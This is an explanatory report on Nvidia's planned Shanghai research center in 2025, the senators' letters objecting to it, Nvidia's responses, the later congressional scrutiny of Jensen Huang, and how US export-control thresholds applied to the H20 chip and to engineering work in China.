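# Nvidia's planned Shanghai research center and congressional scrutiny, 2025

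## What did Nvidia plan in Shanghai, and what did it open?

In May 2025, three news outlets reported that Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the chips on which large AI models run, wanted to open a research and development center in Shanghai. The US government had just restricted the last AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. Nvidia said it was only leasing space for existing employees. Two US senators objected to the project on national security grounds in a letter that month. Eight months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited a new office in Shanghai's Zhangjiang area. Based on public evidence, the office looks more like the move Nvidia described than the larger center described in some reports, though a larger project may also have been under discussion.

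### Nvidia, China and the H20

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out many calculations at once. GPUs were first made for video games, but AI developers now buy them by the thousand because training a model mostly involves simple calculations that can run at the same time. Nvidia's company profile lists revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026 and more than 42,000 employees.

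Since 2022 the United States has required a license to export Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Export controls require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. *Nvidia plans China research centre as export curbs bite* (2025), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, says Washington is worried that the chips could advance China's military systems and erode US dominance in AI.

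Nvidia usually responded to US export limits by making a weaker chip that complied with them. This irritated some US officials, who thought the company should do more to help hold back Chinese AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *Tag Archives*. Nvidia made one such chip, the H20, for China to meet the 2023 limits, and by early 2025 it was the only AI chip the company could legally sell there. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 as well. Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge against its earnings, tied to H20 sales in China and other countries, as CNBC reported in NBC San Diego's *Nvidia says it is not sending GPU designs to China*.

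The administration softened its position within months. According to Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, officials signaled in July that they might allow H20 sales, and President Trump then offered to permit them in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. But Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter it reported that August, and it left China out of its sales forecast.

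China was a major market for Nvidia when the restriction came. Nvidia's Chinese revenue was $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or 13 percent of total sales, according to a May 2025 Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. The share had been 26 percent before the controls, according to the Wall Street Journal. Although the share had fallen, Chinese revenue rose 12 percent over the first three quarters of that fiscal year, according to Qian's *Nvidia CEO Huang Chats With R&D Team in Shanghai*. Huang told CNBC in May 2025 that China's AI market could reach about $50 billion within two to three years and that exclusion from it would be a "tremendous loss". He was arguing against the controls at the time, and his figure is an estimate of the whole market, not of what Nvidia would have earned.

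### Two decades in Shanghai

Nvidia already employed engineers in Shanghai. It registered its company there on 13 July 2004, and NVIDIA's recruitment notice *英伟达半导体科技(上海)有限公司* (2026) lists integrated circuit development, design and testing among the company's lines of business.

The fullest account of what followed is *英伟达中国的4000多名员工，何去何从？* (Guan, Shen and Dong, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet LatePost about the future of Nvidia's staff in China. In 2005 Nvidia sent a manager from its Silicon Valley headquarters to run a chip engineering team in Shanghai. The team had to fit transistors and wires into a limited area of silicon while meeting targets for speed and power. From 2007 it contributed to several generations of GPUs and to Tegra, Nvidia's chip for tablets and game consoles. The Shanghai office became Nvidia's largest in mainland China and mainly does research and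 development. The Beijing staff deal more with customers and partners, and engineers in Shenzhen work alongside the firms that assemble servers and racks.

Nvidia's autonomous driving work in China came later. Wu Xinzhou, who had led autonomous driving at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, joined Nvidia in August 2023 to run its automotive business and began hiring in China. By that December, the driving team there had nearly 300 people.

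Nvidia's staff in China already did chip verification and driving research, two of the tasks that newspapers listed for a new center. That makes it harder to tell whether Nvidia planned a new center or only new premises for existing work.

### The reports of 16 May 2025

Huang flew to Beijing on 17 April 2025, shortly after the U.S. government restricted the H20 (Tam and Tam, 2025, *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China*). On 18 April he met Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng. According to the Shanghai government's *Recap* (2025) of that week's official meetings, Gong urged Nvidia to work more closely with local companies, and Huang called Shanghai a key research and development base. The summary does not mention a new center.

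Four weeks later the Financial Times reported that the two men had discussed a research center in Shanghai. *Nvidia Plans Shanghai Research Centre in New Commitment to China*, by Zijing Wu and Michael Acton, cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to the article, the center would study what Chinese customers wanted and the technical requirements of US rules, while core design and production would stay outside China. The senators cited the article in their letter to Huang, which is on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

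Those two subjects of study are commercially linked because Nvidia needed a chip that stayed under the export rules' numerical limits and that Chinese cloud companies would still want to buy. It was working on one that month. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Said to Build Shanghai R&D Hub Amid U.S. Export Curbs* (2025) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia had told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent about a redesigned chip, with samples possible by June. A center that contributed to such redesigns would be involved in the practice that had annoyed officials in Washington, even if nobody in Shanghai designed the circuits.

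The rest of the Financial Times report, as TrendForce summarized it, was less sensitive:

- Nvidia had already leased new office space in Shanghai, for existing employees and for future growth.
- The Shanghai team would take part in worldwide projects: verification (checking that a chip design behaves as specified before anyone manufactures it), product optimization and autonomous driving.
- Huang wanted to attract Chinese AI talent, and the company had posted several openings in the city.
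- About 2,000 people worked for Nvidia in Shanghai, most of them in sales and support.

GMT8 Press' *Foreign media reports that NVIDIA plans to build a research center* (2025) repeats two further claims from the same article, that the city government had expressed preliminary support and that Nvidia was lobbying the US government for approval. The lobbying is the detail least consistent with a simple office move, since a US company needs no export license to rent office space for its current staff. If the sources were right, Nvidia either had additional work in mind or wanted political cover for a project it knew would look bad.

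Reuters reported the same day that Nvidia was seeking a site in Shanghai for a research and development center, citing three unnamed people close to the matter. Two of them said that the project had gained momentum after Huang's April visit, and two said that the city was willing to offer incentives, including tax reductions. Only one person said that the search had begun in early 2025 and centered on the districts of Minhang and Xuhui, and only one said that the city was considering a substantial amount of land. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters.

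The date of Nvidia's search is thinly sourced. If the search began in early 2025, it came before the H20 restriction, so the project did not start as a response to it.

The Wall Street Journal also covered the plan on 16 May, citing unnamed people. It reported that the mayor had welcomed the plan, that officials had offered tax breaks and less red tape, and that Nvidia was looking to lease office space for existing employees and possible new hires. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia taps Shanghai R&D hub to bolster $50 billion AI-chip market presence* summarizes the Journal as saying that staff would report to headquarters on local demand and would not design or modify GPUs in China.

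The Financial Times, the Journal and Reuters all reported that Nvidia had a project in Shanghai and that the city wanted it. All their sources were anonymous, and the same few people may have spoken to more than one reporter, so the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of sources suggests. The reports also differed on how far the project had gone. The Financial Times reported that the lease was signed, the Journal that Nvidia was still looking for one, and Reuters that the talks also covered land.

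A report two days later could reconcile them. The Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed in GMT8 Press' *The Chinese market has generated $17 billion in revenue for NVIDIA* (2025), learned from internal sources that Nvidia had told employees at a staff meeting about plans for a larger office campus in Shanghai to keep up with the company's growth, and an "iconic" campus at some later date. One employee described the existing office as very crowded and short of workstations. If Nvidia planned to lease floors soon and build a campus later, that would explain both the lease and the land.

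Nvidia acknowledged only the lease. A spokesperson told Shi (2025, *Nvidia clarifies Shanghai expansion plans*) that existing employees needed room as they returned to the office after the pandemic and that the scope of their work would not change.

### The office in Zhangjiang

Huang arrived in Shanghai on 23 January 2026, on his first trip to China that year, and visited a newly opened Nvidia office in Zhangjiang. TechNode (2026) reported the visit, citing people familiar with the matter, and Geopolitechs' *Nvidia’s CEO’s First China Trip in 2026* (2026) also describes it. Huang met employees, answered their questions and reviewed the company's developments in 2025. Neither account gives the office's floor area, lease terms or opening date. Neither mentions tax relief, land or other help from the city, so there is no public basis for saying that Nvidia received the incentives discussed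 in May.

The Zhangjiang office is not in Minhang or Xuhui, the districts named in the Reuters report. The Shanghai government's *Zhangjiang Science City upgrades scientific environment for global innovators* (2025) places the Zhangjiang technology hub in Pudong New Area, a separate district. Nvidia may have changed sites. Alternatively, the person who named Minhang and Xuhui may have been describing the later campus, and the Zhangjiang office may be the space that the Financial Times reported as already leased. The timing fits the second explanation, but nobody has publicly linked the office to that lease.

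Headcount is the best available test of whether anything larger happened, and it barely changed. Qian put Nvidia's workforce in China at nearly 4,000 in January 2025, and Shi put it at over 4,000 that May. TechNode reported nearly 4,000 in January 2026, after growth of 50 to 60 percent over several years, and LatePost reported over 4,000 in November 2026. For Shanghai alone, the Financial Times reported about 2,000 employees in May 2025, and TechNode reported more than 2,000 the following January. These figures are too rough to rule out a few hundred new engineers, but a big new research operation would have raised them noticeably unless Nvidia had cut deeply elsewhere in China, and none of these reports describes such cuts.

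Accounts differ on what those 2,000 people do. The Financial Times described them as mostly sales and support staff. TechNode placed more than 2,000 at the "Shanghai research and development centre", and LatePost, which interviewed employees and read the online work histories of others, called the office mainly a research site. The total was almost the same in each account, so hiring cannot explain the difference. Either one description is wrong or the outlets classified jobs differently. For example, an engineer who tunes Nvidia's software for a Chinese customer could be counted as support or research.

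The later description is more convincing because it fits the chip team's twenty-year history, what Huang told the mayor in April 2025, and the division of labor that puts much of the customer work in Beijing. However, Nvidia has not published a breakdown by job, and TechNode's phrase may cover everyone who works in the building, whatever they do. The distinction matters because giving a better building to 2,000 people who already did mostly research changes Nvidia's work in China much less than turning a sales office into a research center would have.

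Hiring did go on after the move. In July 2026 Nvidia announced a recruitment drive for its robotics team, with jobs in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. TechNode's *NVIDIA expands robotics hiring in China* (2026) lists four areas:

- embodied AI, meaning software that controls a robot's body, including its hands
- simulation, in which robots learn in a virtual environment before they try a task in the real one
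- deployment on humanoid and other robots
- solution architecture, which brings the technology to customers in manufacturing and services

The report doesn't give the number of positions. The hiring drive is weak evidence that the center exists under another name, because the newspapers had not listed robotics among the center's tasks and the jobs are spread over three cities.

Nvidia was also recruiting chip engineers in Shanghai. NVIDIA's *Physical Design Engineer* (2026), an advertisement from May, is for a job laying out GPUs and mobile chips in the team that dates from 2005. NVIDIA's *Circuit Design Engineer* (2026), from August, is for a job designing SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor, for use across the company's products. Both are design jobs in the ordinary sense, so the promise that "core design" would stay abroad must refer to something narrower than all design, such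 as the architecture of a GPU and the code that describes its circuits.

Only the modest parts of the plan reported in May 2025 have been confirmed. Nvidia has a new office in Shanghai, its staff do research, and the company has kept hiring. There is no public record of the parts that would have made the center a new institution, namely the land, the site in Minhang or Xuhui, the approval from Washington, and a group that studies the requirements of US rules. The lack of a record proves little about that group, which could work in any office without outsiders noticing, but the commercial reason for having one has weakened. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Nvidia's position was that export controls had effectively shut it out of China's market for AI data centers.

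Most likely, Nvidia carried out the office move and the larger campus either stalled or was only ever discussed. Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned eleven days later, as Sing Tao Daily's *黃仁勳回歸Nvidia 上海工程師辭職後感後悔 盼重返公司* (2026) reported. During those eleven days, Nvidia held one internal meeting for its sales and field staff and another for the whole company, but according to Guan and colleagues, it did not discuss the future of its China teams at either.

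## What did members of Congress object to, and how did Nvidia answer?

On 28 May 2025, twelve days after the first press reports, two US senators wrote to Jensen Huang to object to the Shanghai center. Nvidia responded by telling journalists that it was moving existing employees into new space and that their work would not change. This addressed whether the center was new, but two of the senators' three objections also applied to the research Nvidia already did in Shanghai, and the company said almost nothing in public about those.

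### The letter from Banks and Warren

Jim Banks is a Republican from Indiana and a close ally of President Trump. Elizabeth Warren, of Massachusetts, is a progressive and the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. The Hill's *Unusual Senate duo presses Nvidia on plans for new Shanghai facility* called their collaboration uncommon, although they had opened a joint investigation earlier that year into private equity's role in the rising cost of fire trucks.

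The senators took their facts about the center from the Financial Times article, a CNBC report and Nvidia's job advertisements, according to the footnotes in the copy on the Senate Banking Committee's website. They wrote that Nvidia dominates the market for AI data center chips and that a company in that position should innovate among "close democratic allies". They also saw the center as part of a pattern, since BIS had needed to tell Nvidia only a month earlier that the H20 now required a license. They called Nvidia's pursuit of Chinese sales "reckless and short-sighted".

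The senators also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had a long record of military-civil fusion, the policy of putting civilian technology at the military's disposal. They added that the party forced foreign companies to hand over technology in exchange for market access, and that the state supported espionage against them. A center set up to understand local customers would fall under Chinese law, which the senators believed officials could use to press Nvidia to share technology or help with surveillance.

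The first of the senators' three specific arguments concerned leaks. Nvidia designs chips and writes software, so its most valuable property is knowledge and digital files. An engineer could pass on a design, or a thief could copy one, without leaving physical evidence and without anyone applying for a license. Nvidia's statements that its core GPU designs would stay outside China therefore did not reassure the senators.

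They also argued that the center "risks violating the spirit, if not the written word" of the export rules. They pointed to the Financial Times report that staff there would study Chinese customers' demands alongside US export requirements, and warned that this work would erode trust between Nvidia and Congress.

The senators' last argument concerned Nvidia's hiring in Shanghai, where it was advertising jobs that included one to "guide the development of next-generation deep learning hardware and software". They expected engineers trained at Nvidia to take their skills to Chinese companies. They wrote that Microsoft and Intel had helped create a generation of Chinese startups in this way, and gave the example of Biren Technology, a GPU company under US sanctions that former Nvidia employees in China had founded.

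The senators wanted answers by 20 June. They put their questions in four groups:

- The first group asked for a timeline and a description of the work. It covered the types of chip involved and how their performance compared with the export thresholds, the investment, the number of engineers and the share who would be Chinese nationals. The senators also asked how the work would differ from what Nvidia already did in China, and whether Nvidia wanted to make chips substantially better at AI while staying technically below the thresholds.
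- The second asked why Nvidia would do this research in China when it could do it in the United States or an allied country.
- The third asked how Nvidia would stop people from stealing its chip designs or CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its GPUs, and how it would stop Chinese companies from poaching its staff. It also asked what Nvidia would do if Chinese officials demanded technology as the price of staying in the market, and whether they had done so before.
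- The fourth asked about any subsidies, tax benefits or other support from China's national or local governments, for the planned center or for existing operations.

The letter does not ask Nvidia to cancel the project. Banks's office described the letter more forcefully a few days later in the press release *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (2025), saying the senators had urged Nvidia to halt activities that could empower the Chinese Communist Party. The two senators' concerns differed somewhat. In the release, Banks said that no American company should help the party "close the AI gap", while Warren asked whether Nvidia was putting its profits ahead of American security. Neither could compel an answer, because individual senators cannot issue subpoenas.

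### The House inquiry into DeepSeek

When the senators wrote, a House committee was already investigating Nvidia over chips that had reached China, rather than engineers who worked there. The House China committee, formally the House Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, opened the inquiry on 16 April 2025, the day after the H20 restriction became public. That day, its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, released a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

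The committee summarized the report in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The report accused DeepSeek of sending American users' data to China and of training its AI on material unlawfully obtained from US models. It also said that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which the company might have acquired in breach of the export controls. The committee wrote to Nvidia demanding answers about its sales to China and Southeast Asia, to find out whether and how Nvidia's chips had ended up powering DeepSeek's models. Nvidia records on DeepSeek became public in January 2026.

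The documented challenge to the center came from the two senators. The committee could not have been responding to the Shanghai plan, because newspapers first described it a month after the committee acted.

The two inquiries shared one concern. The committee accused Huang of directing Nvidia to design a modified chip after the October 2023 restrictions specifically to exploit loopholes in them, and the senators feared the Shanghai center would help Nvidia do something similar. However, Nvidia designed that chip before anyone reported plans for the center, and the committee's summary does not connect the work to engineers in China.

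### What Nvidia said about the center

Nvidia gave its main answers before the senators sent their questions. A spokesperson commented to CNBC on the day of the Financial Times report and to two Chinese outlets the following week. Huang spoke about the letter on 29 May, the day after the senators sent it, at a press conference in Berkeley, California, about a new supercomputer. Nextgov's *NVIDIA to keep Shanghai operations despite lawmaker concerns* reported his remarks.

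| Date (2025) | Speaker and source | What Nvidia said | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Spokesperson, to CNBC (NBC San Diego) | It was sending no GPU designs to China "to be modified to comply with export controls" | Whether designs went there for other purposes; whether staff in China would study the US rules |
| 21 May | Spokesperson, in writing to China Daily (Shi) | It was "simply leasing a new space for existing employees"; "The scope of work will remain unchanged" | What the existing work was; whether more hiring or a campus would follow |
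| After the letter of 28 May | Spokesperson, by email (The Hill) | The same two points, in nearly the same words | The same matters, along with safeguards and Chinese subsidies |
| 29 May | Huang, in Berkeley (Nextgov) | "The Shanghai site has been there for a decade and a half"; operations would continue | Whether Nvidia was adding anything to the site |

Nvidia's statement about GPU designs was narrow, covering one kind of technology going to one country for one purpose. Nvidia was also denying something the Financial Times had not reported, since the newspaper's sources had said that core design would stay outside China. The sources had described research into customers' needs and the requirements of US rules. An engineer in Shanghai could do that research and send the conclusions to California without receiving a GPU design, and Nvidia's statement would still be true. The company repeated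 the denial to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, on 20 May.

CNBC also quoted an unnamed source who went further, saying Nvidia was sending no intellectual property or GPU designs to China at all. That is hard to reconcile with the Shanghai chip team's work on several generations of GPUs, because engineers cannot lay out a circuit without data that describes it. The source may have meant only that the new office would bring no new transfers. Nvidia did not make this broader claim in its own name, so it is not a company commitment.

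Nvidia's statement about the leased space was a clearer denial. If the scope of work would not change, Nvidia was not setting up a new kind of research group. But Nvidia did not describe the existing scope, so the assurance was informative only to people who already knew it. The Financial Times had reported that the lease allowed for future growth as well as current staff, and Nvidia addressed only the current staff. After the senators' letter arrived, the spokesperson gave The Hill essentially the same answer China Daily had received a week earlier, so at that point the company had provided no further information in response to the senators' detailed questions.

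In Berkeley, Huang also stressed continuity. He said that Nvidia had been in China for 30 years and that the Shanghai site was about 15 years old. Nvidia registered its business in Shanghai in 2004 and started a chip team there the next year, so he may have had a particular office in mind. The site's age was a good answer to the suggestion that Nvidia was suddenly moving research to China, but it did not address the worry about leaks, because an engineer who has worked in Shanghai since 2010 can give away a design as easily as a new recruit can. Nor did it address the worry about training people who later join Chinese rivals, since a long-established office has, if anything, had more time to train them.

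These statements fully answered one question in the senators' letter, which was how the center's work would differ from Nvidia's existing work in China. Nvidia said it would not differ. The senators also asked about improving chips while keeping them below the thresholds. Nvidia said where it would not modify its GPU designs, but did not say whether it was seeking such improvements.

Huang had partly addressed the choice of location before the letter was written. In late April he told reporters that half of the world's AI researchers were Chinese, and he called AI "the industry that we will have to compete for". On 21 May he told a conference in Taipei that the export controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, energy and the government support to accelerate their development", according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Hill cited. These remarks explain why he would want to employ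 people in China and why he thought the controls counterproductive, but not why any particular research had to happen in Shanghai.

In these statements Nvidia did not disclose the size of its investment, a breakdown of the engineers by nationality, or its safeguards against theft or official pressure. It also did not say whether it was receiving Chinese subsidies or tax relief. This omission is notable because Reuters and the Wall Street Journal had both reported that Shanghai was prepared to offer incentives, and Nvidia could easily have said so if it had accepted none. The company may have withheld the other details for commercial reasons, such as protecting the performance targets of unreleased chips.

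It is unclear whether Nvidia sent the senators a written reply by their deadline. Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* described the exchange three weeks after the deadline and mentioned only the spokesperson's comment about leased space. Companies sometimes answer such letters privately, so the lack of a published reply is not good evidence that Nvidia ignored the letter.

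### From Shanghai to smuggling

Banks and Warren wrote to Huang again on 11 July 2025, before he traveled to China. They worried that his visit could lend legitimacy to companies that work closely with the Chinese military, or that he might discuss "exploitable gaps" in the export controls. They asked him not to meet representatives of companies that were working with China's military or intelligence services, were suspected of undermining export controls, or were on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions.

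The mention of gaps recalls the senators' earlier argument about the spirit of the rules, but they were now worried about Huang's own conversations. In May Nvidia had mostly said that nothing was changing in Shanghai, but in July it argued that dealing with China was good for the United States. That was a policy claim, which the senators could dispute but facts about an office lease could not settle. Nvidia's spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily that "America wins when U.S. technology sets the global standard" and that China had one of the world's largest populations of developers, who were making open-source models and non-military applications.

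By the following summer Warren was pursuing a different problem. On 1 June 2026 she wrote, this time without Banks, to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Brooke Seawell, the director who chaired the board's audit committee. In *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee listed the criminal cases that she cited. Prosecutors had alleged the following:

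- the diversion to China, by way of Thailand and Malaysia, of GPUs worth millions of dollars
- unlawful shipments, some of them only attempted, of Nvidia's advanced H100 and H200 data center chips, worth $160 million in all
- the diversion of $510 million in servers

Warren said the cases undermined Huang's public claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". She also questioned his claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. She asked whether the board was properly overseeing compliance and set a deadline of 18 June. The committee's announcement does not mention the Shanghai center. Warren's case was stronger than it had been a year earlier, when the senators based their objections to the center on anonymous press reports and on what might happen there. Allegations in an indictment still need proof, but they describe particular shipments and schemes.

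In November 2026 congressional attention shifted to Huang himself, after reports that he had been in contact with a former executive of the Singapore computing company Megaspeed. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. A congressional committee asked Huang to a closed-door meeting and sought information about Nvidia's protections against espionage (Combs 2026, *Nvidia pushes back after Jensen Huang asked to closed-door meeting in Congress*). Huang resigned on 12 November (PBS News 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*). When the board reinstated him on 23 November, Nvidia said that senior US officials had given the board input and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk, although its own investigation would continue. House members questioned him privately for more than 11 hours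 on 1 December. Huang said he did not believe he had given the former executive sensitive data (Stanciuc 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). At a public Senate hearing on 3 December he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Three House chairmen did not name the Shanghai office among their subjects when they announced the private interviews (*Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026). The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, did not mention it in his opening statement, which dealt with smuggling, intermediaries and remote access to chips (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia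 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Members may still have asked about the office during the private interview, whose transcript two House committees released on 4 December (ABC News 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released*).

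## What does US law let Nvidia's engineers in China do?

US law lets Nvidia employ engineers in China, and much of the work newspapers described for Shanghai needs no government permission. Nvidia needs a license to send even its own engineers there the technical knowledge required to design or make a chip above certain performance limits. Without a license, the engineers can still study those limits and find out which chips below them Chinese customers would buy.

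### Design data as an export

BIS's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, whether it is in a file or an engineer explains it over the phone. Technology is controlled if it needs a license for a particular destination. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a license to send China the technology for developing or producing restricted AI chips. Information on how to use those chips is not controlled in the same way, and neither is published information or the results of fundamental research.

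The regulations define "development" broadly, as every stage before mass production, including design research, layouts and the testing of prototypes. But they cover development information only if it is required to reach the restricted level of performance, so a general method that engineers use on any chip would not normally be covered.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines any transmission out of the United States as an export. If Nvidia's California headquarters emails a chip layout to its Shanghai office, that is therefore an export, just as it would be if Nvidia emailed the layout to a customer there.

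The rules differ for a Chinese engineer working in California. Normally, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Boston College's *Key Definitions* says this is the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. For the advanced AI chip controls, however, BIS left deemed exports out of the license requirement. It kept that exclusion in 2023 while asking the public whether it should. Nvidia could therefore show a layout to a Chinese engineer in California without a license, but would need one to send it to the same engineer in Shanghai. BIS has imposed a few deemed-export requirements on other technology for making integrated circuits. Its summary of its November 2026 changes does not mention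 deemed exports.

The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for license applications involving China, and it applied to technology as well as chips. Applicants can overcome that presumption, and Nvidia had received permission for this kind of work before. In 2022 it warned investors that a new license requirement might delay the H100, then its newest data center chip, and force some operations out of China. Soon afterward, in September, it told them that the US government had authorized the exports and transfers needed to continue developing the chip. Outsiders cannot easily find out which licenses Nvidia holds now, because the law generally requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential. BIS can share some of it with congressional committees.

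### How the H20 fits under the limits

The 2023 limits rest on two calculations. The first, total processing performance (TPP), measures computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. Manufacturers usually count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the rule uses its highest TPP, excluding the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for data containing many zeros.

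The second calculation measures how tightly that power is packed:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable die area is the area of logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added this measure to prevent what it called "technical workarounds", in which a buyer would combine many small chips to match a restricted one.

For data center chips, the rule created two tiers:

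- The stricter tier covers a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A company could send these chips to China without a license if it notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days.

The H20 is generally understood to use the same silicon die as the H100, with many of the computing units switched off.

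| Measure | H100 (SXM version) | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area, mm² | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Link to other GPUs, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 |

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below the 2,400 limit, and its density is about 9 percent below the 3.2 limit. Nvidia therefore avoided both the license requirement and the notification process.

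The H20's large die kept it out of the lower tier. At the same computing speed, any die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have had a density of 3.2 or higher, which would have put the chip in that tier. Nvidia also could not have made the chip much faster. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 avoids the lower tier only if its density is below 1.6, which would take more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, well beyond the largest single die that standard chipmaking equipment can print. Nvidia probably chose the H20's TPP of 2,368 to stay just under the 2,400 threshold.

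### Why the H20 was restricted anyway

The calculations leave out memory bandwidth, which is how quickly a chip can read data from its memory. Bandwidth matters a great deal when a language model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and its computing units are often idle until the data arrives. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but about a fifth more memory bandwidth, so it was a poor substitute for training a model but a much better one for running it.

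BIS closed this gap in April 2025 with a notice to Nvidia, without changing the published thresholds. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the notice required a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

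A separate rule already required a license when a supplier knew its chips were going into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops of single-precision computing power, or 100 of double-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. In a July 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, published by the House China committee (2025), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that roughly 4,550 H20s would reach the single-precision threshold. He added that the Chinese internet company Tencent had reportedly used H20s to train a large model and had "almost certainly" needed a cluster above that size. Moolenaar inferred this from the size of the project, and the letter doesn't say how many chips Tencent used. Even if he is right, that would not show that Nvidia broke the rule, because the rule depends on what the supplier knew.

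### Letter and spirit

Nvidia had designed chips to fit US export controls before the H20. The first controls, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's computing speed but had slower links. Within a year, BIS concluded that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good as restricted ones for training AI, so it dropped link speed from the test and added performance density. Because BIS no longer measured link speed, Nvidia restored the fast links in the H20 and cut its computing power instead.

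That history is the best argument for the senators' charge that the Shanghai center might violate the spirit of the rules. BIS wrote that the controls were meant to limit China's access to computing that could support its military, and a chip that keeps most of the useful capability works against that purpose. Moolenaar argued that the H20 should be compared with what Chinese companies could buy at home, not with better American chips, and he cited a US official's estimate that Huawei could make only about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. By that comparison, the H20 added substantially to China's AI capacity even though Nvidia had slowed it down.

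The counterargument is that a company that obeys the numerical thresholds is doing what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected when it set them. BIS revised the thresholds when companies complained that the calculation was unclear, and said it wanted focused controls that left civilian trade alone. When one commenter suggested that companies' compliance programs made more controls unnecessary, BIS answered that such programs "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". If a product that complies is still too powerful, BIS can change the rule, as it did in 2023, or send a notice, as it did in 2025.

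The reply is legally correct. The H20 was below every published limit when BIS sent the notice that the senators cited against Nvidia. The notice created a new requirement, so it isn't evidence that Nvidia had ignored an old one. The charge is stronger as a criticism of the company's conduct, because Nvidia understood better than anyone which capabilities the formula missed.

Moolenaar proposed replacing the fixed limits with one set slightly above the best Chinese chips, which would rise as Chinese chipmakers improved. This would tie the controls more closely to their purpose, but Nvidia could still design chips to the limit.

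### Which Shanghai tasks need a license?

US limits on the work of Nvidia's engineers in China depend mostly on which chip they are working on and what data they receive. The table shows how the rules apply to the work reported for Shanghai.

| Task | License needed? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researching customers' needs and US export rules | No | Headquarters sending controlled design data to help with the research |
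| Physical implementation of restricted GPUs | Probably yes | Whether the data is required to reach the restricted performance |
| Verification of restricted GPUs before manufacture | Often | Whether the engineers receive circuit descriptions or only tests and results |
| Testing samples of restricted GPUs | Yes, to ship the samples to China | Remote testing may avoid an export |
| Software libraries | Usually not | Unpublished details of restricted or unreleased chips |
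| Driving systems | Usually not | A military customer, or use of a restricted chip |

Physical implementation is the clearest case, because the regulations list layouts as part of development. Employees told Guan and colleagues that the Shanghai team cannot see the RTL source code of Nvidia's GPUs, which describes their digital circuits. Withholding it reduces what the team could leak, but an engineer still needs a description of the circuits to place them on the silicon, and that description may be controlled too. Working only on the H20 would not necessarily avoid the problem, because if it has the same die as the H100, the two chips' layouts are largely the same.

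Verification is harder to classify. An engineer who runs tests and reports which fail may learn little about the design, but tracing a failure to its cause may require seeing the circuits. The public descriptions of the Shanghai jobs do not distinguish between these two kinds of work clearly enough to classify them.

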